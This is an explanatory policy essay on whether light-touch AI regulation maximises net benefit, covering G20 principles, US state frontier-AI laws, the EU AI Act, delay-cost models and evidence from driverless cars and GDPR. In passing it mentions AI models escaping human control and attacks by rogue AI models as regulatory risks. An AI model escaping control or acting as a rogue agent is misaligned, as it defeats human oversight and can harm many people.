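# Does light-touch AI regulation maximise net benefit? The arguments for and against

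## What light-touch regulation is and what net benefit means

Light-touch regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) places few AI-specific duties on developers before they release a system. The government relies instead on existing law, voluntary standards, disclosure, and liability once someone has been harmed. The alternative is to impose duties such as testing, audits, approval or licensing before any harm occurs.

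Supporters argue that light-touch regulation maximises net benefit, meaning total benefits minus total harms and the cost of the rules, summed over everyone affected. Opponents reply that the gain comes from moving risk onto people who did not choose it, and that even a larger total would not be enough to justify light-touch regulation. Both sides are comparing one set of rules with another, so the fact that AI may help to cure cancer supports light rules only if stricter ones would delay the cure.

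### From no new law to a licence

AI regulation covers a range of regimes, though people often argue as if there were only two options. At the lightest end, a government passes no AI law, but existing law still applies. Discrimination law covers a lender whose model rejects applicants because of their race, and product liability law covers a carmaker whose software fails. Voluntary commitments come next, and a developer can drop them without penalty. Disclosure laws require developers to publish their safety practices and report accidents, but developers still choose the practices. Audit requirements add an outsider who checks whether the developer followed its published practices. Under an approval regime, like the one for medicines, an official must approve each product before it goes on sale. Under licensing, a company needs permission to do the work at all.

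The big step in regulation is from requiring audits to requiring approval. Without an approval requirement, a developer can decide for itself to release a product and face the consequences. An approval requirement keeps the product off the market until an official acts.

The most widely endorsed statement of the light-touch position is the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on the text on 2 September 2026 at a US-hosted meeting in North Carolina (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). Under the principles, governments apply existing sector rules first, aim any new rule at gaps that existing law cannot fill, and prefer standards that set an outcome to standards that prescribe a method. When they assess a regulation, they also consider "the opportunity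 cost of delayed or forgone adoption", which is the benefit lost because a product or capability arrives later than it would have.

The agreement is looser than its reception suggests. The US technology adviser Michael Kratsios planned to ask countries to "reserve" new regulation for novel considerations, according to remarks that Reuters saw and GDN Online carried. Ministers settled on the slightly weaker word "focus". The principles treat the cost of delay as one consideration "among other factors", do not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and describe only what ministers "aim to" do. A government can sign the agreement and still keep a strict AI law. The European Union did so, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, used the occasion to warn of new threats, including attacks by rogue AI models, as Bloomberg reported in *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20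 members* (2026).

American federal policy is harder to place. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework in three steps:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of a model's hacking ability, whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
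- The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- Developer and government together choose those partners.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement.

On paper, then, this is a voluntary regime near the light end. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls it voluntary "in name only", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes it as de facto licensing. Anthropic's experience is one reason to take them seriously. The company had to withdraw its newest models that June after a federal ban on foreign users, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. A developer that saw this may not feel free to decline an invitation.

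Outsiders cannot check the framework because it is secret. Axios reported that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The White House finalised the document in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that would normally welcome a voluntary scheme, objected that the public would not learn the evaluation criteria or which companies take part. The secrecy also makes net benefit hard to work out, because outsiders cannot measure how long the process holds a model back or what risks it catches.

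### State laws and the European Union

The states have regulated AI more than the federal government has. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to scale back and discourage state AI rules that conflict with a federal agenda that the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) called "lighter-touch". Three states nonetheless have laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. All three laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

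According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group to find another approach. SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), contains no such bar. It requires a developer with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, which the state enforces.

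The framework needs to address only catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or escape from human control. Bad medical advice that a chatbot gives to a thousand people one at a time falls outside this definition and remains subject to existing law.

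In July 2026, Illinois added a requirement for independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 and may not tie the auditor's pay to the findings. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees this as a shift from disclosure to verification. The shift is limited, because the auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with its duties, and a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. From January 2027, a large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement looks closer to business registration than to a licence, because the statement identifies the company,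 its offices and its owners.

New York's RAISE Act sits between the other two and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, compared who can sue under each act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
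| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Whistleblowers, over retaliation | Barred | Barred |

Penalties are modest. Illinois can fine a developer up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and up to 3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the large-developer rules.

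The European Union can do much more. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Developers can still release a general-purpose model without the Commission's permission, though the Commission can step in afterwards. The EU's approach is therefore stricter than auditing but less strict than requiring approval before release.

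### Permissionless innovation and its opposite

The idea of light-touch regulation is older than current AI models. On 1 July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy for the young commercial internet. Under the framework, the private sector should lead, governments should avoid undue restrictions, and any necessary laws should be predictable, minimal and simple. Many American supporters of light AI rules treat the later rise of large US internet companies as proof that this approach worked. But that is only one case, and the internet of 1997 had many advantages besides its legal regime.

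Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, turned the approach into a general doctrine in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He proposed that people should by default be allowed to experiment with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society should deal with other problems as they arise. He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which serious possible harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm.

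The precautionary principle has strong and weak forms. The strong form requires an innovator to prove a product safe before selling it. The best-known official version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is much weaker. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government could accept that and still weigh costs against benefits. Thierer also accepts restrictions where the evidence of serious harm is good enough, so he and supporters of the weak form disagree mostly about who carries the burden of proof and how strong the evidence must be.

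In *Regulating AI*, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, makes the case for light-touch regulation explicitly in terms of net benefit. He offers six principles. Regulators should balance benefits against risks, including the risks of going slowly, such as cancer deaths from delayed drug discovery and crashes that self-driving cars would have prevented. They should compare AI with humans, "not to the Almighty". They should remove existing obstacles, from permits for data centres to the patchwork of state AI laws. Where a new rule is warranted, the regulator that already knows the field should oversee it, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices, rather than a new AI super-regulator. Regulators should avoid rules that shield today's leading companies from competitors, and Furman suspects that licensing does this. They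 should address job losses and inequality through training, wage subsidies and taxes, because no regulator can tell in advance which advances will replace workers.

Furman argues that society should not even insist that machines match human performance, because they improve with time and their future gains count as benefits. By this test, a self-driving car slightly worse than the average driver could be acceptable today if the benefits of its expected improvement outweighed the harm to the people it hits in the meantime.

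Furman also writes that regulation would produce more net benefit under cost-benefit analysis than under the precautionary principle "almost by definition". This is right in the sense that a regulator who aims at net benefit should get more of it than one who aims at something else, provided the estimates are reasonably good. But a regulator who weighed the costs and benefits and concluded that a disaster was fairly likely would impose strict rules, and would still be following Furman's first principle. Whether cost-benefit analysis supports a light touch depends on how large the benefits, delays and harms are, and Furman gives examples of these without adding them up. Furman's description of the European approach, under which AI must wait "until it is proven absolutely safe", also does not match the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose models.

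### Net benefit as a comparison

To add them up, take two regimes, one lighter and one stricter, and ask what changes on moving to the lighter one:

**Net gain from lighter rules = B + C − H**

B is the benefit of people using AI earlier or more widely, C is the costs that companies save on compliance and agencies save on enforcement, and H is the extra expected harm. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its size. All three terms are differences between the regimes, so benefits and harms that would occur under both cancel.

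A difference of one percentage point in how much a test reduces the risk of an accident can decide whether lighter or stricter regulation has the greater net benefit. Suppose a product is worth 2 billion dollars a year to its users and a testing rule would delay its release by three months. Skipping the test gains 500 million dollars from earlier use and saves 20 million in testing costs. If the test would have cut the chance of a 30-billion-dollar accident by one percentage point, skipping it adds 300 million dollars in expected harm, and the lighter regime is better by 220 million. If the test would have cut the chance by two percentage points, the added harm is 600 million, and the stricter regime is better by 80 million. Hardly anyone can estimate such a probability that precisely for a new technology.

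Each term raises difficulties. B may not be positive, because people use a technology less when they distrust it. California's legislators cited public trust as one reason for SB 53, and the G20 ministers linked trust to broad adoption. H has to include external harm, meaning harm to people other than the developer and the paying user, which the price does not reflect. Adding deaths to dollars requires a common unit. US regulators use the value of a statistical life, which prices small changes in the risk of death at a rate of about 10 million dollars per expected death. "Everyone affected" includes foreigners, whom a national regulator may not count.

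The claim that light-touch regulation maximises net benefit also means that no other regime would do better. A supporter who shows that it beats licensing has not shown that it beats disclosure with audits. The natural way to test the claim is to ask whether each added duty would prevent enough expected harm to outweigh the delay and paperwork it causes. The best regime might well be light in most areas and strict in a few.

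Governments' stated aim is also not quite net benefit. In the statement they issued alongside the principles, G20 ministers spoke of maximising benefits "while protecting our peoples from risks". This could mean maximising benefits minus harms, or it could mean limiting how much risk people should have to bear, whatever the benefits. Under the second reading, a positive net gain is not enough.

### The case for and the case against

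The argument for light-touch regulation rests on four premises:

1. The benefits of AI are large, and it is urgent to have them.
2. Rules in advance delay those benefits.
3. The harms are small, or people can correct them after they appear.
4. The total is what counts.

B is large if the benefits are large and the delays are real, and H is small if the harms are small or correctable. If both hold, the sum is positive, which is reason enough to prefer the lighter regime if we judge by the total.

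Opponents mostly grant that the benefits are large and that rules take time. But they argue that the calculation should include only the benefit lost to delay, since much of what AI will do for people would arrive under either regime. Delays also vary enormously, from the federal framework's 30 days to years of clinical trials.

They deny that the harms are small or correctable. Harms can be corrected afterwards only if someone can withdraw the release, victims can recover damages, and the government can act in time. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, stress how hard it is for governments to respond quickly enough. Technology changes faster than lawmakers can keep up, which scholars of technology law call the pacing problem. Winter and Bullock argue that anyone who thinks truly transformative AI is possible should want governments to go to great lengths now to keep their options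 open.

Opponents also object to judging regulation by its total net benefit, because the total can be positive even when some people bear the harms and others get the gains. An opponent who argues that the harms are large has to estimate them, or at least give a reason to believe that they exceed the benefits lost through delay. The objection to using the total requires no such estimate, but anyone who makes it has to say how much benefit the rest of society should give up to spare those who would bear the risk.

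## What getting AI sooner is worth

The argument that AI's benefits are urgent enough to justify lighter rules depends on how much people would lose if those benefits came later. That loss depends on whether a rule holds back research or only the use of its results.

### Two kinds of delay

Suppose a rule slows the research itself. Every future improvement arrives D years late, and people get the same stream of benefits as before, only later. Economists compare benefits at different dates by discounting them. At a discount rate r, a benefit D years away is worth exp(−rD) times the same benefit today. The whole stream shrinks by that factor, so:

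**Share of value lost when progress is delayed = 1 − exp(−rD)**

With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a delay of one year, this is 1 − exp(−0.05), or 4.9 per cent.

Now suppose the rule holds back only use. Developers keep working while the product waits for permission, and on release day users get the version that exists by then. They lose the benefits of the first D years and nothing afterwards. If yearly benefits start at b and grow at a rate g, the total without a delay is b/(r − g), provided r is larger than g. Taking away the first D years leaves exp(−(r − g)D) of that total, so:

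**Share of value lost when use is delayed = 1 − exp(−(r − g)D)**

With growth of 2 per cent, a one-year delay costs 1 − exp(−0.03), or 3.0 per cent.

| Length of delay | Progress delayed (r = 5%) | Use delayed (r = 5%, g = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 10 years | 39% | 26% |

If AI's benefits grow faster, a short delay in using it loses a smaller share of their total value, because the lost years are the earliest ones, when the technology is worth least. The loss in dollars barely changes. If benefits start at 10 billion dollars a year and grow at 2 per cent, they are worth 333 billion in total, and a year's delay costs about 10 billion. If they grow at 4 per cent, the total is 1,000 billion, and a year's delay still costs about 10 billion. Opponents of light rules can truthfully call this a tiny part of what AI will eventually be worth, and supporters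 can truthfully reply that the loss, whether counted in dollars or lives, is permanent.

The 30-day row is roughly the loss if the federal framework held back every new model for its full 30 days. The delays do not add up as long as the developer works on the next model during each wait, so users stay 30 days behind.

Some technologies improve mainly by being used. Banning their use also delays their progress, so the higher figure is more accurate for them.

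### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the standard example of a technology that improves with use and whose delay leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled the effect of delay for the research institute RAND, whose *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their scenarios. In the first, Americans can buy a driverless car in 2020 that is 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on near-perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040 and have saved 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first.

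Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them. This is less surprising than it sounds. The model's cars are safer than people from the first day and improve faster the more they drive, so it is hard for waiting to win. The numbers also leave out public anger. Kalra warned that a backlash against a single crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than anything else, and put the right threshold somewhere between slightly better than human and nearly perfect. (Kalra's husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company. RAND states that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the research.)

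Kalra was right to worry about a backlash. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. According to *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), those two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

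Driverless cars have now driven enough miles to check whether they are safer. By June 2026, Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo's researchers used a similar method in a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

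Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The three researchers did this because, in the years they studied, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal road safety agency, while human drivers often reported nothing. They then compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans.

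| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Any that a reasonable person would report | 68% | 60–75% |
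| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

The intervals for Waymo's own figures come from an exact Poisson calculation using its crash rates and mileage, and they treat the human rate as known. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. That count could rise to four or five, because Waymo doesn't include a crash in this category until it has the police report.

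How much safer the cars are depends on the comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, after weighting for dense streets and correcting for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 for the wider urban area. They find that Waymo had only 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes of all kinds than human drivers there. In Austin, where the sample was small, it had slightly more. They also note that nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people who could be injured. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can be safer than that average and still be less safe than a careful driver.

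A fair estimate of the harm from delaying driverless cars should compare them with new human-driven cars, which are also getting safer. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made this comparison using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90 per cent fewer than the latest human-driven models, so improvements in newer cars explain very little of the gap.

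A reduction in deaths is harder to measure. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, too few for a precise estimate. Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths.

Still, I see little room to doubt that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. When its fleet was driving a little over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. Keeping that fleet off the road for a year would mean about 45 more such crashes. If the pause also delayed the fleet's growth, the number would be much higher, because every later year would have fewer driverless miles.

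Driverless cars are close to an ideal case for early release. A crash happens at a known time and place, so researchers can count the harm and compare it with the record of human drivers. Each crash hurts only a handful of people, and the operator can take the fleet off the road, as Cruise did in October 2023. Bystanders benefit too. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93 for human drivers. Bad advice from a chatbot has none of these advantages. It leaves no police report, and nobody knows how often the user's friends would have given worse advice.

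Even here, the evidence depends on a federal rule, which has required companies to report crashes since 2021. The rule does not require them to report mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. These data can't show whether the other companies' cars are safe enough to release early.

### Medical diagnosis

The possible benefits are larger in medicine, but the evidence comes from simulated patients. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the company's study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. In the system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, consider what each would cost, and argue about the diagnosis.

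*Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026, iNews24) reports that Microsoft tested an AI system on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system was right in 83 per cent of them, while doctors were right in 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches and 22 per cent without. On cases from American emergency departments, which are closer to ordinary practice, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent.

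The doctors were generalists working alone. Syzov (2026) points out in *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnosis in Complex Cases* that hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams, and that Microsoft tested neither. The comparison is most relevant to the many patients who have no specialist to turn to. Syzov also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and part from Microsoft's panel. If so, the system will keep improving while hospitals wait to use it, so the formula for delayed use is the better guide.

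EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. If the emergency result holds up in practice, the system would get 33 more diagnoses right per 100 patients. If doctors accepted its answer in half of those cases, and a correct diagnosis improved the outcome for one in five of those patients, about three patients in 100 would do better. I made up both of those fractions. The study of real patients that Microsoft has arranged with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston could provide measured values.

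Good test scores have misled hospitals before. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but did far worse in hospitals, so releasing it a year sooner would have been worth very little.

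### Productivity across the economy

Estimates for the whole economy differ so much that they can support almost any view of what a delay costs. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is near the bottom of the range. It estimates that AI will profitably take over about 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a gain over the whole decade of about 0.66 per cent in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

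Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), put different readings of the evidence into the same formula and got a median of about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years, once adoption was widespread.

These figures can be turned into a cost of delay by assuming an economy of 30 trillion dollars, roughly the size of the American one, in which output rises in line with productivity. Being one year behind on Acemoglu's path would cost about 20 billion dollars in each year of the decade. On Goldman Sachs's path, it would cost about 450 billion. A 30-day delay would cost between about 1.6 billion and 37 billion dollars a year.

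All three estimates predate today's AI agents, which can do much longer and more varied work than the models of 2023 and 2024. I therefore think Acemoglu's figure is too low. The highest figure may still be too high, because firms can take years to reorganise their work to use what a model can already do.

### If organisations set the pace

This gap between what AI can do and how much it is used is the main reason to doubt that delaying AI developers does much harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but argue that the pace will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly AI's capabilities improve. In their example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but the drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years. They also ask whether computer simulation or reformed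 institutions could make testing faster.

The usual historical parallel is electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around electric power, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, and they find that its use already trails invention by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

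Whether a delay in releasing an AI system matters then depends on when the slow work of adopting it begins. Suppose a hospital needs five years to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and connect its records before a diagnostic system helps anyone. If that work starts only when the system goes on sale, a one-year delay in its release means patients benefit a year later. But if the hospital is already two years into the work, using an older model, and can switch to the new one at the end, the same delay doesn't affect when patients benefit, because the new model will be ready before the hospital is.

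Supporters of early release reply that the five years do start with access, because managers have to try a tool to find out how to redesign a job around it. Waymo's growth fits this. According to Teoh and colleagues, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year its public service opened there, and 20.9 million in 2024. It seems unlikely that Waymo could have achieved this growth before opening the service, so a year's delay in 2020 would probably have delayed most of it by a year.

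RAND's two scenarios fall in between. Releasing the cars in 2040 instead of 2020 delays the point at which they cover 80 per cent of miles by only 10 years, from 2060 to 2070, because buyers adopt a near-perfect car more quickly.

I find the reply convincing for the first product of its kind but much weaker for an upgrade. A city cannot begin adapting to driverless taxis until some arrive, but a law firm that already uses last year's model can go on reorganising while a government tests this year's. Most rules for frontier developers concern the next model in a series, so a short delay should usually reduce the benefits by less than the productivity figures suggest. The exception is a model that can do something its predecessors could not do at all.

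Rules on use are different because they prolong adoption, which is already the slowest stage. If a hospital is ready to use an AI system but the law forbids it, patients go without the benefits for as long as the ban lasts. Kapoor and colleagues think resistance has gone too far when people oppose driverless cars that are safer than human drivers, or ban AI from giving legal advice. They accept that slowing change can give people time to shape it, but object when protecting the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

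This is a problem for the light-touch position as governments usually state it. The G20 principles call on governments to apply existing sector rules first, and those rules decide whether a hospital, a court or a taxi company may use AI. A country could place no AI-specific duties on developers and still have the most harmful delays, because of medical, legal and transport rules written before the technology existed. Furman's call to remove existing obstacles partly addresses this. Anyone mainly concerned about delay should probably focus more on those rules than on a 30-day test of a new model.

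## How rules raise costs and what they do to innovation

Besides delaying a product, a rule can make it too expensive to build or too risky to finance, so users never get it.

### Fixed costs and thresholds

Much of the work of complying with a rule doesn't depend on how many customers a company has. A company writes one risk assessment whether ten people use its product or ten million. The EU's AI Act requires much of this work for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission estimates the added cost for certain high-risk systems at 23,850 to 40,400 euros each, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*.

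Suppose two companies each sell one such system and keep 10 per cent of revenue as profit. At the upper figure, a start-up with revenue of 500,000 euros would lose about four fifths of a year's profit and might well drop the product. A company with revenue of 50 million euros would lose less than 1 per cent of its profit.

Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but this can discourage firms just below the threshold from growing. Suppose the duty applies only above 1 million euros of revenue. The start-up would pay nothing. But a company with revenue of 990,000 euros would cross the threshold by winning a 30,000-euro contract and would then owe 40,400 euros, which is more than the contract would bring in, so it would do better to turn the contract down.

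French firms seem to innovate less when growing would subject them to more regulation. Once a firm in France has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used data on French firms and their patents to show that an unusual number of firms have just under 50 employees, and that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply at that size.

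Firms near the threshold might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the three economists also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in export markets they already served. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, as if they did not want to grow.

Aghion and colleagues fit a model of the whole economy to these results and estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profit. This lowers innovation by about 5.7 per cent, which would cut annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. Firms' behaviour near the threshold is well measured, but the economy-wide estimates depend on the model. Aghion and colleagues also note that they estimated only the costs, so the rules could still be worth having if society values job security highly enough.

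A threshold at 50 employees affects thousands of ordinary firms, but the American state laws on frontier developers apply their main duties only to companies with more than 500 million dollars in revenue. If those duties cost 5 million dollars a year, a company at the revenue threshold would pay 1 per cent of its revenue, and would be unlikely to limit its growth to avoid that. But a well-funded company could train a powerful model before it had much revenue, and so escape the main duties.

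Estimates of the AI Act's total cost depend heavily on who made them. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes new technology rules, put the cost at 31 billion euros over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. It also warned that a small business with one high-risk system could pay up to 400,000 euros. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the Center had applied high-risk costs to far too many systems. They expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to count as high-risk.

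Much of the gap between 40,400 and 400,000 euros comes from one item, a quality-management system, which is a set of documented procedures for the whole company. A medical-device maker already has one, but a five-person software company may have to build it from scratch, so the higher figure could be closer to its actual cost. All of these figures are forecasts made before any company had complied.

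### Waiting and legal uncertainty

Waiting for permission to sell also hurts a small company more than a large one. A start-up that spends 300,000 dollars a month and has 5.4 million in the bank can last 18 months without revenue, so a six-month wait uses up a third of its money. A large company can meanwhile keep selling its other products. Few AI-specific rules impose such a wait today, since most require documents and reports instead.

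Uncertainty about what the law requires can do damage even where it causes no delay. An investor can subtract a known compliance cost of 100,000 dollars from a company's value, but will find it much harder to price a duty that might cost nothing or lead to a fine of several per cent of worldwide revenue.

A company that follows the EU's official technical standards can presume that it complies with the AI Act, but most of the standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

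The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. They will apply to AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws from August 2028. The Council, which represents the member governments, gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

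Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly gained time. That seems fair about cost, because a company that would have paid 40,400 euros in 2026 will pay about the same in 2027. The extra time is more useful than Raposo allows if the standards arrive during it, since companies will then know what to build. If the standards don't arrive by then, Europe will have added 16 months of uncertainty.

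Large fines can also lead a company to leave a market it barely depends on. If a large developer earns a tenth of its revenue in the EU, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover equals 30 per cent of its EU revenue. If its lawyers can't tell whether a new product complies, the safest choice is to launch it elsewhere first.

Companies have already delayed products in the EU under other laws. Google released its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, about four months after the US and UK, because Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information. Apple held back its iPhone AI features over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and released them in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the US. Both delays lasted months rather than years, and each company chose its own release date and had an incentive to blame the regulator.

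### The evidence from Europe's privacy law

The most detailed measurements concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. The GDPR restricts how companies use the personal data of people in the EU and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. It is a useful comparison for AI rules because it covers software, applies to foreign companies and has many vague requirements.

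*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the regulation took effect, the monthly number of deals for EU ventures fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the number for American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by INFORMS, the paper's publisher. The relative fall was about 31 per cent for ventures that depended on data and 34 per cent for early-stage deals.

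One would expect that pattern if the law was responsible. However, a comparison between regions can exaggerate the loss. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Paris, the European count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the gap grows by two deals although only one has moved. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world outside the United States gave similar results, which makes this less of a worry. The data also cover less than a year after the law took effect, and the fall was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

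A follow-up found a narrower effect. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, in Europe and the United States. This comparison rules out causes that affected all European industries at once, such as a slowing economy. In the data-reliant European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the other groups. American investors also led fewer rounds. One likely reason is that a distant investor finds it harder to judge whether a start-up complies with European law.

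*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It reports that about a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent.

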